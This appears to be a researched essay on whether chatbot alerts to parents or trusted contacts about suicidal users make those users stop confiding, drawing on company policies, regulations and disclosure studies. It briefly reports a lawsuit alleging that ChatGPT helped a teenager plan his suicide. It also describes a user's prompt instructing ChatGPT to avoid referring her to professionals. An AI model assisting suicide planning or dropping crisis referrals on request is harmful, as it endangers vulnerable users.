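# Would chatbots that alert other people about suicidal users cause those users to stop confiding in them?

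## What chatbot escalation is and the argument that it silences people

Third-party escalation means telling someone outside a conversation, such as a parent, a friend, an emergency contact or the police, that a person in it appears to be at risk of suicide. Doctors, school counsellors and crisis lines have done this for decades, and some makers of AI chatbots have done it since September 2025. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began by alerting the parents of teenagers, and in May 2026 it added alerts to a person chosen by an adult user. Meta followed in July 2026 with alerts to parents. A Chinese regulation that took effect the same month requires companion chatbots to contact a user's guardian or emergency contact.

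Many people might trigger such alerts. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT can reach out to a friend if you're at risk*, OpenAI told the BBC that more than a million of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users express suicidal thoughts in their chats each week. Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, put that number at several times the volume of 988, the American suicide and crisis line.

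Some suicidal users may confide in a chatbot because they expect it to tell nobody. Once they learn that the company behind it might alert someone, they may stop confiding in it, and the company would then have no warning to pass on.

### Terms

Suppose that Hannah, who is 24, tells a chatbot that she has been thinking of killing herself. This is a *disclosure*, which means telling a person or a chatbot about one's own suicidal thoughts or behaviour. Her thoughts are *suicidal ideation*, a term that covers everything from a passing wish to be dead to a definite plan. The chatbot shows her a helpline number, and the company then messages her sister that Hannah may be at risk. The message is an *escalation* because it alerts someone else, which showing Hannah a helpline number does not do.

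It is also a *confidentiality breach*, which means telling someone else what a person said in confidence, whether or not the law or a policy allows it. "Breach" here implies no blame. The breach would be *collaborative* if Hannah had agreed to the message or the company had helped her tell her sister herself, and *non-collaborative* if the company wrote to her sister without her permission.

When Hannah opened her account, she may have read that the company sometimes contacts a relative. That line is a *warning*, an advance statement of when others may be told. The *threshold* is the level of apparent risk at which the company tells them. A company with a high threshold waits until it judges that someone is at *imminent risk*, meaning they may attempt suicide within hours or days, while a company with a low one may act on a single bleak sentence. If Hannah was only drafting dialogue for a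 short story, her sister has received a *false alert*. If Hannah remembers the warning and so writes only that she is tired, or closes the window, that is *suppression*. Suppression is measured as the share of people who would have disclosed but stay silent, soften what they say or leave because others may hear of it.

### How an alert happens in ChatGPT

Trusted Contact, the feature for adults, is off until a user turns it on. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the sequence, and its help page, *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, adds detail.

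Users who are at least 18 (19 in South Korea) and have a personal account can nominate one adult in the settings. They must give that person's email address and can add a phone number. ChatGPT sends the person an invitation that explains the role, and the person has one week to accept. If the person declines or doesn't respond in time, the user can nominate someone else, but ChatGPT has no one to alert until someone accepts.

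From then on, automated systems look for talk of suicide that indicates what OpenAI calls "a serious safety concern". Neither page defines the phrase further. When the systems find such talk, ChatGPT shows the user a notice that OpenAI may notify the contact, encourages the user to get in touch with that person first, and suggests ways to start the conversation. OpenAI promises that no human reviewer will see the conversation and the contact will not be notified unless the user has received this notice.

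A small team of trained reviewers then reads the conversation and judges whether the concern is serious. OpenAI aims to complete the review in under an hour. If the reviewers think the concern is serious, the contact gets a brief message by email, text, WhatsApp or inside ChatGPT. The opening, quoted by Engadget, says the user "may be going through a difficult time" and asks the contact to check in. Further details say that suicide came up in a potentially concerning way, but the message leaves out the conversation itself. OpenAI's sample also tells contacts that they are not responsible for keeping the user safe, and advises them to call the emergency services if they fear for the user's immediate safety. OpenAI describes the feature as "not an emergency service".

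The order of these steps matters to the argument about silence because users disclose first, then learn in the same conversation that someone may be told. They can then call the friend themselves, which makes the breach more like ordinary help-seeking. They can also take back what they wrote, call it a joke, or leave. Reviewers may therefore read a conversation whose last messages the user wrote knowing that others might see them. The breach is collaborative in that the user chose the contact, but they may have given that permission months before the message is sent. They can remove the contact in the settings at any time.

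### Alerts to parents

OpenAI's alerts to parents about teenagers work through linked accounts. *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* explains that either the parent or the teenager can send the invitation to link, and the other must accept it. Alerts are then on by default, though the first may not be possible for a few hours. Trained reviewers check for serious self-harm concerns, including suicide risk, and for signs of disordered eating. OpenAI may also tell a parent if it deactivates the teenager's account over conversations about violence. Parents get a short description of the concern but never the transcript.

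Two differences from the adult feature could affect what a teenager does. First, OpenAI describes no notice to the teenager between detection and the message to the parent, so the published procedure gives the teenager no chance to speak first. Second, a teenager can unlink the accounts at any time, but OpenAI then tells the parent. No parent reviews an adult's decision to remove a trusted contact, and the adult could have declined the feature without anyone knowing it was offered.

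Meta's alerts go to parents who use Instagram's supervision tools. Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026) describes a dedicated AI system that finds conversations with the company's assistant, Meta AI, in which a teenager makes a clear reference to hurting themselves, "even if that reference is subtle". Staff review every flagged chat before an alert goes out. They alert the parent even when the teenager's intent is ambiguous, and Meta accepts that some parents will be alerted without real cause for concern. *Meta will alert parents to teens' self-harm chats with AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the alert omits the teenager's exact words and includes advice on raising the subject. The alerts started in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada, with other countries to follow by the end of 2026. Meta already alerted supervising parents when a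 teenager repeatedly searched Instagram for suicide or self-harm terms within a short time.

OpenAI took a similar position in *Introducing parental controls* (September 2025), acknowledging that it might sometimes raise an alarm when there was no real danger and judging that better than staying silent. By their own descriptions, both companies have thus chosen a fairly low threshold for minors.

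Anthropic's published protocol for its chatbot Claude, by contrast, includes no message to a relative or friend. Automated systems look for expressions of suicidal thoughts and then show the user a banner leading to helplines through a partner, ThroughLine. The banner can also appear for fiction about suicide or when a user asks how to help somebody else. The protocol mentions internal procedures for concerns that reach the company in other ways, such as user reports, but does not specify what staff may do under them. Claude's consumer service is for adults only, so the question of alerting parents does not arise in the same way.

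### When the police may hear

In *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026), OpenAI commits to notifying law enforcement when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. For users who may hurt themselves, the same statement lists crisis resources, alerts to parents and the trusted-contact feature, which had not yet launched. OpenAI had already said in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that it was not then referring self-harm cases to the police, because conversations with ChatGPT are so private. A month later, it was working out when to contact law enforcement or other emergency services about a teenager, for instance if life was in imminent danger and no parent could be reached.

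Meta announced in July 2026 that it was building a way to contact emergency services when a conversation with Meta AI suggests that an adult or teenager is at imminent risk of suicide. It has long contacted them about posts on Facebook and Instagram, and it counted more than 19,000 such referrals worldwide in the previous year. People may see a private chat with an assistant quite differently from a public post, so the experience with posts is little guide to how chatbot users would react.

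Police can also become involved indirectly, because OpenAI's messages to trusted contacts and its advice to parents both refer them to local emergency services if danger seems immediate. A user who trusts OpenAI not to call the police therefore also has to trust the contact or parent who gets the message.

### What the law requires

China's Interim Measures for human-like AI services, which took effect on 15 July 2026, require providers to alert a third party in some cases. According to City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese law firm's translation of the full text, Article 13 says that when a provider finds that a user is showing extreme emotions, it must generate calming content and encourage the user to seek help. When the user clearly shows signs of an extreme, life-threatening situation, such as carrying out self-harm or suicide, the provider must step in with suitable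 help and promptly contact the guardian or emergency contact. Article 12 requires providers to collect those contact details when users register. Article 13 does not require the user's agreement at the time, so the regulation permits a non-collaborative breach and in some cases compels one.

The duty applies only to services that simulate a human personality for continuing emotional interaction, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). It does not cover work assistants, educational tools or question-answering services that involve no such interaction, and the rules probably do not apply to providers abroad. A violation that endangers life or health and results in harm can lead to a fine of up to 200,000 yuan, about 30,000 US dollars.

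According to Carnegie Endowment (2026), an earlier draft also required a human to take over the conversation whenever a user clearly raised self-harm, and the scholar Jeremy Daum objected that a stranger suddenly appearing in a chat the user thought was private could make matters worse. The final text dropped the takeover requirement but kept the call to the emergency contact. That call raises a related difficulty, though the contact is at least someone the user knows.

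American laws instead focus on directing the user to help. New York's statute, in force since 5 November 2025, requires operators of AI companions to detect suicidal ideation and refer the user to crisis services, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires operators to maintain a protocol that includes notifying "the user" of a hotline or text line, according to the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots*. The law's phrase "including, but not limited to" leaves operators free to do more. Operators must also publish their protocol, so a Californian user can look up what will happen.

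Other states have copied this design. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report for Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science, counted 16 states that had enacted chatbot laws in the first seven months of 2026, and said most proposals include detecting a crisis and referring the user to support. The Oregon and Washington laws start on 1 January 2027, as Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* notes. Congress had passed no chatbot law by the time of the Virginia report. One bill that had passed the House of Representatives would require chatbots to give minors crisis resources, which again is a duty towards the user. OpenAI and Meta therefore choose for themselves whether to send alerts in the United States, and at what level of risk.

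### The argument in five premises

The worry that alerts silence people is easy to state in a sentence, and the sentence hides several separate claims. The argument needs all of these:

1. People tell chatbots about suicidal thoughts because they expect that others will not know.
2. They learn, or come to believe, that the company may tell others.
3. That knowledge silences some of them.
4. The people it silences lose something of value.
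5. The loss exceeds what the alerts gain.

Someone who accepts that alerts stop some users from confiding can still favour them by denying either of the last two claims. It is also possible to reject the first claim, on the view that people confide in chatbots mostly for convenience, and conclude that alerts do little harm.

Three kinds of evidence bear on the argument, and they differ in strength. One is *stated intentions*, or what people say they would do. Kwesi and colleagues recruited 354 American adults who use chatbots for emotional support at least monthly, and asked them to imagine a new chatbot with one privacy control, such as the power to delete a conversation. Each participant rated four of nine controls on a seven-point scale, from a strong decrease in willingness to use the chatbot to a strong increase. Deletion raised willingness most. A second login step lowered it because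 it got in the way at a vulnerable moment, although participants recognised that it protected them. The results suggest that privacy features change how willing people feel to confide. The study doesn't estimate how much alerts would discourage confiding, because its scenarios concerned anxiety, low mood and relationship trouble, and none of the nine controls involved telling a third party.

*Observed behaviour* is what people did when tested. A researcher might give a warning to a random half of the participants and compare how many in each group report suicidal thoughts. This answers the question more directly than a survey, because people are poor at predicting what they would do in a crisis. But people may answer a researcher's form differently from how they would talk to a chatbot when alone at night.

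Deaths are the outcome that matters most, but they are the hardest to learn from. Suicide is rare enough that a study of a few hundred people will usually record none. National suicide rates can also change with the economy, the availability of treatment or the way coroners classify deaths, which would make the effect of a new chatbot feature hard to detect. A fall or rise in deaths after a company introduced alerts would therefore be weak evidence of whether the alerts had worked or had silenced people.

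### What would count for or against each premise

NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts that she kept from her therapist, parents and best friend, and who later died. Her case is consistent with the idea that people confide in chatbots because nobody else will find out. But she could instead have confided in ChatGPT for other reasons, such as its being available at any hour or her not having to worry about upsetting it. The case also can't show whether a warning about alerts would have stopped her from writing, or whether an alert would have saved her. Better evidence would come from asking many people why they hid suicidal thoughts, and from comparing what the same people tell a machine and a human under the same promise of privacy.

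Users' knowledge of alerts probably differs from one service to the next. A ChatGPT user who has enrolled a trusted contact has agreed to the arrangement. One who hasn't has no trusted contact for OpenAI to notify, so the feature can silence them only if they mistakenly believe it applies to them, perhaps because of a headline. Chinese users of companion apps give an emergency contact at registration and have reason to wonder what it is for. Users can also wrongly believe that their chats are protected. Kwesi and colleagues cite earlier research in which many users believed that health-privacy law covered their chats, though their own participants often doubted that privacy controls would work as promised. Surveys of users' beliefs would help test the premise that they know about alerts, but the companies' published rules would not settle it.

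The natural way to test whether knowing about alerts silences people is to randomise which users are warned about them. Counts from the companies' own records would also help, but a fall in the number of users writing openly about suicide after a launch could have several causes. Users might be holding back, the service might be attracting different people, or some users might have told a friend and no longer needed to write. Others might have moved to a chatbot that sends no alerts, in which case the first service would count them as silenced even though they were still confiding. Alerts could also lead people to confide more. Kwesi and colleagues point to research on a "control paradox", in which people reveal more when they have more control over their information, and choosing one's own contact is a form of control.

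If alerts stop people from confiding in a chatbot, how much they lose depends on what it would have done for them. It might have listened, shown a helpline, or persuaded them to tell somebody. It might also have done harm. Engadget reported on a lawsuit over a teenager who had told ChatGPT about four earlier suicide attempts. The suit alleged that ChatGPT then helped him plan his death. OpenAI told the BBC that it had since improved the chatbot's responses. If a chatbot serves suicidal people badly, they lose less by not confiding in it, and the case against alerts is weaker. Testing whether confiding helps would require following people who disclosed suicidal thoughts to a chatbot and comparable people who did not.

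The last premise is a comparison, and some arithmetic makes plain what it involves. Take everyone who would disclose to a given chatbot if it sent no alerts. Let *s* be the share whom alerts silence, and *v* the average loss to each of them. Among those who still speak, let *e* be the share about whom the company tells someone, and *g* the average benefit of doing so, with useless and harmful alerts pulling the average down. Alerts do more harm than good when

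*s* × *v* > (1 − *s*) × *e* × *g*.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 people would have disclosed suicidal thoughts, that alerts silence 5% of them, and that the company escalates 2% of the rest. Alerts would then silence 50 people and be sent about 19, so each alert must do about 2.6 times as much good as each silence does harm for the good to equal the harm. If alerts silence only 1%, the required ratio falls to about one half. If they silence 20%, it rises to 12.5. When escalation is rare, silencing even a small share of people can therefore do more harm than the alerts do good, but only if staying silent harms those people substantially.

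The formula assumes that the people who fall silent are a random sample of those who would have spoken, but they may not be. People with a definite plan have the most reason to fear that someone will intervene. If they stop writing, *e* shrinks as *s* grows, and the alerts miss the people they were built for. If the people who fall silent mostly have passing thoughts, the average loss is likely to be smaller and the alerts still reach most of those in danger. An overall fall in disclosure of five per cent, for example, could occur in either case.

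## Why people hide suicidal thoughts from other people and tell a chatbot

The argument against alerts rests on the claim that people tell chatbots about suicidal thoughts because they expect nobody else to find out. Studies of therapy patients can help test this claim, because many patients hide such thoughts from clinicians who might tell others, and researchers have asked them why. Researchers have also asked chatbot users what they wanted when they wrote to a chatbot. Nearly all of this evidence is self-reported, so it may miss reasons that are painful to admit or that the questionnaire did not list.

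### Why patients don't tell their clinicians

McGillivray, Rheinberger and colleagues (2022), in *Non-disclosing youth*, surveyed 513 Australians aged 16 to 25 (median 17) who had both had suicidal thoughts and seen a mental health professional in the past year. Of those who said whether they had told the professional about the thoughts, 39% (191 people) had not. The questionnaire let them tick any number of reasons from a list.

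| Reason for not telling the professional | People | Share of the 191 |
|---|---|---|
| Worry that the professional would not keep it confidential | 133 | 70% |
| The thoughts interfered with life less than other problems did | 81 | 42% |
| The thoughts would pass, or were a phase | 80 | 42% |
| Fear of judgement or a bad response | 74 | 39% |
| The thoughts had become a normal part of life | 74 | 39% |
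| A professional could do nothing about them | 65 | 34% |
| The professional had never asked | 61 | 32% |
| An earlier disclosure had gone badly | 25 | 13% |

Worry about confidentiality was by far the most common reason for hiding suicidal thoughts, but each person ticked about three reasons on average. A promise of secrecy would therefore not have been enough for everyone who wanted one. Someone who also thinks the thoughts are a passing phase may see no point in telling anyone.

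These answers allow a rough estimate of suppression. In the same survey, 299 people had told their professional. If all 133 who worried about confidentiality would also have done so under a guarantee of secrecy, the total would have been 432, and the worry kept 31% of them from telling. The true share is probably lower, because other reasons would have kept some of the 133 from telling anyway. But the estimate leaves out people who told their professional a milder version of the truth, which is also suppression.

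The people who hadn't told a clinician were in less danger on average. They had less severe suicidal ideation, and 28% of them had attempted suicide, compared with 59% of those who had told one. This is mildly reassuring, but an attempt often brings someone to a clinician's attention, so the attempt may explain the disclosure. And the 28% includes 54 people with a past attempt whose clinician didn't know about their suicidal thoughts.

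The researchers also asked all 513 participants what would make them more likely to tell a professional. Two thirds chose knowing that the information would stay confidential. About half chose each of these: being asked about suicidal thoughts by the professional, believing that treatment could help, getting a response without judgement, and having more frequent or severe thoughts. A chatbot can ask about suicidal thoughts and respond without apparent judgement whether or not its maker sends alerts.

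The survey does not show who the respondents wanted to hide their suicidal thoughts from. A 17-year-old may well want to hide them from a parent, but McGillivray and colleagues had too few participants to check whether confidentiality mattered more to those under 18.

Among psychotherapy clients who hide suicidal thoughts, the main fear is involuntary hospitalisation. In the doctoral dissertation *Concealment of Suicidal Ideation in Psychotherapy*, Blanchard (2017) asked 107 clients who had hidden such thoughts from their therapist what made it hard to be honest. They answered in their own words, and coders sorted the replies. Just over half (52%) mentioned involuntary hospitalisation, while only 8% mentioned other people finding out. In total, 73% named some practical consequence, a group that also includes unwanted medication and damage to a career. Among clients who had been dishonest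 in therapy about other subjects, such as sex or drug use, only 14% ticked practical consequences as a reason.

About a fifth of the 107 people said they had kept quiet about their suicidal thoughts because they would never act on them. Most of this group also feared consequences, so in effect they feared a false alert, in which a therapist mistook a passing thought for a plan.

Fear of hospital should affect how far this evidence applies to chatbots. A message asking a friend to check in doesn't commit anyone to hospital, but the user can't be sure that the friend won't call the emergency services. A user who sees an alert as the first step towards hospital may react to it much as Blanchard's clients reacted to their therapists.

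Blanchard also asked 64 of the concealers what their therapist could do to make honesty easier. Nearly half wanted some assurance about reporting. Twenty wanted a promise that the therapist would not report them, eight wanted to know in advance what would trigger a report, and four wanted a say in the decision. Thirteen thought that nothing would help. The eight who wanted to know the rules are a small group, but a clear warning might make them more willing to speak, which complicates the worry about alerts. *Exploring Barriers to Crisis Support*, a 2026 study of young adults, describes a student who held back from a university counsellor because she had moved from another state and did not know the local reporting laws.

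### Shame as a rival explanation

The reasons people give most often depend partly on how researchers ask. When clients in Blanchard's survey answered in their own words, 16% mentioned shame or embarrassment. When the survey later offered a list of reasons, 62% of those who answered chose shame or embarrassment. McGillivray and colleagues' list included fear of judgement but neither of these, so their results may understate how much shame kept people quiet.

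In other studies, the most common reasons were emotional. *Assessment of Patient Nondisclosures to Clinicians of Experiencing Imminent Threats* (2019) reports that 37% and 38% of people with suicidal thoughts in two large online samples of Americans had kept them from a clinician. The most common reason for withholding information was embarrassment, at just over 70% in both samples, followed by not wanting to be judged or lectured. The percentages for reasons also cover people who had withheld depression, abuse or sexual assault, so they are a less exact guide to why people hide suicidal thoughts than Blanchard's.

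Peterkin, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Rates and Reasons for Concealing Suicidal Ideation From Clinicians*, asked 6,770 adults in 12 countries who had ever had suicidal thoughts whether they had denied or concealed them from a clinician. The proportion answering yes ranged from 7.2% in Taiwan to 48.2% in the United States. A gap this large suggests that concealment depends heavily on circumstances, though differences in who took part could account for some of it. The most common category of reason, at 35.6%, was "negative internal experiences", which seems to cover painful feelings rather than feared consequences.

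Many people hide suicidal thoughts because they fear what a clinician will do, and this was the most common reason in the two studies that asked specifically about suicidal thoughts in therapy. Shame is another reason, and a promise of confidentiality does little to help someone who is ashamed to tell another person.

### What people want from a chatbot

Ipsos BVA's *L'impact des usages de l'IA sur la santé mentale des jeunes européens* (2026), a survey for the French privacy regulator CNIL, covered 3,800 people aged 11 to 25 in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland. Among the 1,000 French respondents, 68% found it easy to talk about their problems with friends, 61% with parents, 51% with AI tools and 37% with a psychologist. But among those whose answers to a screening test suggested an anxiety disorder, 58% found it easy to talk to AI, 55% to friends and 36% to parents.

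About half of people aged 11 to 25 found it easy to talk to AI, and this share varied little with age. The share who found it easy to talk to their parents fell from 85% among 11- and 12-year-olds to 38% among those aged 21 and 22. Chatbots overtake parents in the late teens mainly because fewer young people find their parents easy to talk to.

Ipsos BVA asked the 475 French respondents who had taken personal problems to AI why they did so. The most common answer was that it is always available (51%). Respondents also said that it was easier than talking to a real person (40%), that they felt heard without judgement (36%), and that they could talk about things they told nobody (35%). This last answer rose to 43% among those with signs of an anxiety disorder. It fits the claim that people confide in chatbots because others won't know, but doesn't establish it, since someone can tell a chatbot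 what they tell nobody else without having thought about who might read it.

Ipsos BVA also asked whether AI can be trusted to keep what people tell it secret. Of the French respondents, 22% said yes, completely, 34% said partly, and 44% said no. People who confide in AI may be more trusting than those who don't. But nearly half of the respondents used AI for personal matters and only 22% fully trusted it to keep secrets, so many users must confide in it without being sure that it is private.

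The French survey's questions were about problems in general. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) is more relevant to suicide because it collected written accounts from 53 American adults who had turned to a chatbot during a mental health crisis. The three most common reasons, which did not include secrecy, were fear of human judgement (33%), having no professional or friend available at the time (32%), and fear of burdening somebody (26%). However, only four of the 53 described active suicidal ideation, and the researchers recruited participants through the website and newsletter of a charity, Mental Health America. Teenagers in *Navigating self-injury in a digital world* (2026) gave similar reasons. One found a chatbot easier to open up to "because you know it's not human", and another liked being able to rant without annoying anyone.

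Alerts may deter some users from confiding in a chatbot, depending on which of the three reasons they had for using it. A user who came because the chatbot is available at 3 a.m. loses nothing, since alerts don't change that. But someone who wrote to ChatGPT so as not to worry her mother has a strong reason to avoid a service that may message her mother. So does someone afraid of judgement, if the company would alert the person whose judgement they fear. One of Ajmani and colleagues' participants was distressed about being LGBTQ+, had not come out, and lived among people the participant described as judgmental. An alert to the family, even one that quoted nothing from the chat, might have led to the conversation this participant was avoiding.

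Alerts can take away what people came to a chatbot for, even if they chose it over a person without thinking about privacy. On Ajmani and colleagues' figures, between a third and three fifths of users were motivated by fear of being judged or of being a burden, depending on how many feared both.

Chatbots are not most people's first choice for confiding suicidal thoughts. Heo, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Seeking Help from Chatbots for Suicide Thoughts*, asked 58 people with significant depression or anxiety where they would seek help for such thoughts, and they rated chatbots below both friends and family and professionals. The sample is small, and people may not act as they said they would. The result suggests that those who do tell a chatbot are a minority with particular reasons, so the behaviour of users in general may be a poor guide to theirs.

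### Experiments on talking to machines

A chatbot seems to offer both secrecy and freedom from judgement, so it is hard to tell from surveys which of the two matters to people. Experiments can change the listener and measure whether people reveal more. *Theory of Mind and Self-Disclosure to CUIs* (Cox, 2025), a short review of research on conversational software, describes several. Pickard and a colleague found that people were more likely to reveal something shameful to a voice with no body than to an agent with a body or a human interviewer. Wang and colleagues found that people were more willing to disclose personal information to something called an "algorithm" than to a person or an "AI assistant". Some studies find that people feel more judged when a machine seems more human, although Cox notes that the results conflict.

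These findings suggest that people reveal more because they don't feel judged. Participants in laboratory studies usually know that researchers will see their answers, whether a person or a machine asks the questions. If they still reveal more to a voice without a body, they can't be doing so only because they believe nobody will ever know.

Privacy plays some part, however. Cox reports research by Sundar and Kim in which people who believed that machines are more secure and trustworthy than humans were more likely to give a chatbot personal information. In Cox's own studies, users worried about privacy when a chatbot recalled their earlier words exactly, while some who used a chatbot with no memory between sessions said they hadn't felt judged, and one compared it to keeping a journal. Privacy and freedom from judgment are hard to separate here, since a listener who forgets what you said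 can neither hold it against you nor repeat it. Kwesi and colleagues found that people liked being able to delete conversations, which also fits either explanation.

These experiments varied how human the listener seemed or how much it remembered, but not who might hear about the conversation afterwards. They give some reason to expect users to say less if they know that a reviewer may read the chat and a friend may get a message, because those users once again have a human audience. The experiments can't show how much less, and what people revealed in them was far less dangerous to admit than a plan to die.

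### Would a silenced user tell someone else?

If an alert policy stops someone from confiding in a chatbot, the effect on that person depends on what they do instead. They may be better off if they tell a sister, but if they tell nobody, they lose whatever help the chatbot gave.

The average loss to each silenced user, which the earlier formula called *v*, can be split up accordingly. Let *p* be the share of silenced users who go on to tell a person they would not otherwise have told. Let *G* be what they gain by doing so, over and above what the chatbot did for them, and let *L* be what each of the others loses. Then

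*v* = (1 − *p*) × *L* − *p* × *G*.

If the gain and the loss are equal, *v* falls to zero once half of the silenced users turn to a person. If the gain is three times the loss, *v* falls to zero once a quarter do. Beyond that point, silencing users on the chatbot helps them on average, and the argument against alerts fails. Users who would have told a friend anyway count with those who don't turn to a person, because their silence with the chatbot doesn't lead them to tell anyone new.

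Nobody has measured *p*, but studies of therapy patients give some idea of how many people have someone else to tell. Of the 191 young Australians who hadn't told their clinician, 111 had told someone else and 80 had told no one. Blanchard asked 60 clients whether they would ever be more honest about their suicidal thoughts, and 33 said probably not with anyone, while seven said they would be with family or friends alone. People who had been dishonest in therapy about other subjects were much less likely to rule out telling anyone. These figures describe people who held back from a clinician, and the 111 may have told a friend long before they met the clinician. Still, the figures suggest that a large share of silenced users, perhaps around half, would tell no one.

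After their conversations with a chatbot, 20% of Ajmani and colleagues' participants sought professional care and 18% talked to someone such as a friend or relative. None called a helpline, even when the chatbot kept suggesting one. The chatbot seems to have helped some participants turn to other people, and they would have lost that help if they had not confided in it. But the study had no comparison group, so some of them might have sought care or talked to someone anyway.

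Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,805 American adults under 50 for *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*. About 35% used AI for mental health support at least weekly. Among 511 of these users who had ever seen a mental health professional, 28% said they had seen one less often since they started using AI this way, though they may have had other reasons, such as recovery or cost. People with suicidal ideation had more than twice the odds of being heavy users, after adjustment for depression, anxiety and having nobody to confide in. Even so, nearly 60% of all respondents named family as a usual source of support, and almost as many named friends.

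Using a chatbot and seeing a clinician often go together, but users tend not to tell their clinician about the chatbot. McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, found that young people who had recently talked to a doctor about their mental health were more likely than others to have asked a chatbot for advice. Yet 63% of all those who had asked a chatbot had told nobody about it. In *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2026), 64% of the chatbot users in treatment had not told their therapist about the conversations.

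Studies of people who go online about suicidal thoughts differ on whether those people also confide in others. *Characteristics of Suicidal Patients Who Engaged in Suicide-Related Internet Use* (2025) found that British patients who used the internet for suicide-related purposes were more likely than other patients to have told someone about their thoughts, most often a mental health professional. The paper also cites two studies in which young people who went online for help were less likely to tell someone offline. If chatbots follow the same pattern, adults who stopped confiding in them because of alerts would tend to be people who also talk to others, while teenagers who stopped may have been telling nobody else.

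Users put off by alerts might also move to another service. In Heo and colleagues' study, people who intended to use chatbots for suicidal thoughts also tended to favour anonymous online sources, and were less inclined to turn to friends once the researchers adjusted for their general willingness to seek help. The suicide-prevention researcher Holly Wilcox told NPR that nothing stops a ChatGPT user from opening a second account with no trusted contact. That user would still have the chatbot's help, but the company could not alert anyone.

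Sophie Rottenberg told only ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts. She died in February 2025, months before OpenAI sent any alerts. According to WKBW, she used a prompt that turned ChatGPT into a therapist called Harry and told it not to refer her to professionals and to keep everything private. Those instructions strongly suggest that she wanted secrecy, and she might never have written about suicide if she had read that the company might contact her parents. But even in her case, it is hard to know whether alerts would have stopped her from confiding.

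Yet those who favour alerts can point to the same facts. Only the company could have known, and her family was well placed to respond, since she was living with her parents and her father is a psychologist who studies depression. An opt-in alert would probably not have reached them, because someone who wanted that much privacy is unlikely to have nominated a contact. A compulsory alert might have, if she had not known about it or had confided in the chatbot anyway.

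Her mother, Laura Reiley, believes the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to other people. She told NPR that without it, more of the distress would have spilled over into her daughter's relationships with her friend, her therapist or her parents. If Reiley is right, losing the chatbot would have helped. But Reiley also describes her daughter as deeply ashamed of not coping, and that kind of shame silences people who have never used a chatbot. Rottenberg had the chatbot throughout that winter, so her silence towards the people around her doesn't show whether she would have confided in them without it.

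## Whether people say less when told that others may be informed

A single death like Sophie Rottenberg's cannot show whether alerts make people confide less. An experiment could, by warning a random half of chatbot users about alerts and counting who still discloses suicidal thoughts, but no existing study has done this. Some studies randomised people but asked only what they would do. Others collected real answers about suicide without randomising anyone, and people were answering a doctor, an army or a research team rather than a chatbot. Most of the studies found that people report less when someone else may be told, but estimates of the reduction range from about a seventh to seven eighths.

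### What pupils said they would tell a doctor

Ford and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 562 pupils at three suburban high schools in California (*Influence of physician confidentiality assurances on adolescents' willingness to disclose information*, 1997). Each pupil listened to a recording of a visit to the doctor, in which the doctor promised complete confidentiality, promised confidentiality with limits, or did not mention confidentiality. The pupils then filled in an anonymous questionnaire about how they would behave with that doctor.

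Among pupils who heard either promise of confidentiality, 46.5% were willing to talk about sex, drugs or mental health, compared with 39% of those who heard none. The promises also raised the share who would go back to the doctor from 53% to 67%.

Alerts raise the narrower question of what happens when a listener admits to limits instead of promising complete secrecy. In the trial, 72% of pupils would go back to the doctor who promised complete confidentiality, compared with 62% for the doctor who mentioned limits. The abstract reports this gap only for return visits, so the trial is weaker evidence that limits stop pupils from talking during a visit.

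The doctor who mentioned limits still did better than the doctor who said nothing, by 62% to 53%. A nine-point gap between groups of fewer than 200 pupils is just within what chance could produce, but it makes sense if pupils suspect doctors of talking to their parents. *A Matter of Trust*, a review of confidentiality in the treatment of minors, describes this fear and cites a study in which most adolescents had never discussed confidentiality with their mental health provider. A limited promise is good news to a pupil who assumes the worst, but bad news to someone who assumes that nobody reads their chats with ChatGPT. The French survey for CNIL found people of both kinds, so a warning could make some users more open and others less.

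The pupils in this trial only imagined a visit. They were an ordinary school sample, so probably few were in serious distress. The result for sensitive information also combines mental health with sex and drugs, and pupils may hide cannabis use from a doctor for very different reasons than they hide suicidal thoughts.

### Warning teenagers that parents will know

The largest drop in reporting comes from a study that recorded real answers about suicidal thoughts. *Truth and consequences* (Lothen-Kline, Howard and colleagues, 2003) compared what adolescents in a prevention study reported before and after the consent form warned that others might be told. *Observational research with adolescents* (Ruiz-Canela, Lopez-del Burgo and colleagues, 2013) reports that among these 12- to 17-year-olds, 8% reported suicidal thoughts when promised confidentiality, compared with 1% when the researchers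 said they would share information with parents.

The rate fell by seven percentage points. If the warning caused the whole drop, it kept about seven of every eight teenagers who would otherwise have reported suicidal thoughts from doing so.

This study comes closer than any other to the situation of a teenager whose parents may get an alert, but its figure probably overstates the effect of an alert. The researchers did not assign the two consent forms at random, so anything else that changed between the two periods could also have moved the rates. Unless the sample is huge, a rate of 1% also represents very few people, and one or two more reports would shift it noticeably. The researchers also told teenagers bluntly that they would share information with parents, whereas staff at OpenAI and Meta read the conversation first and may decide against an alert. Finally, most of the 8% probably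 had passing thoughts, as most people with suicidal ideation in a general sample do, and those are easy to leave off a form.

### Asking the same people twice

*The Impact of Varying Levels of Confidentiality on Disclosure of Suicidal Thoughts* (Anestis and Green, 2015) compared the answers that the same people gave with and without consequences. In the study, 789 members of the United States National Guard, four fifths of them men, completed two measures of current suicidal thoughts. They knew that their answers on one could lead to a referral to on-site military mental health staff, and that nobody would report their answers on the other to those staff. On the measure that could lead to a referral, 6.0% reported suicidal thoughts, compared with 9.4% on the other.

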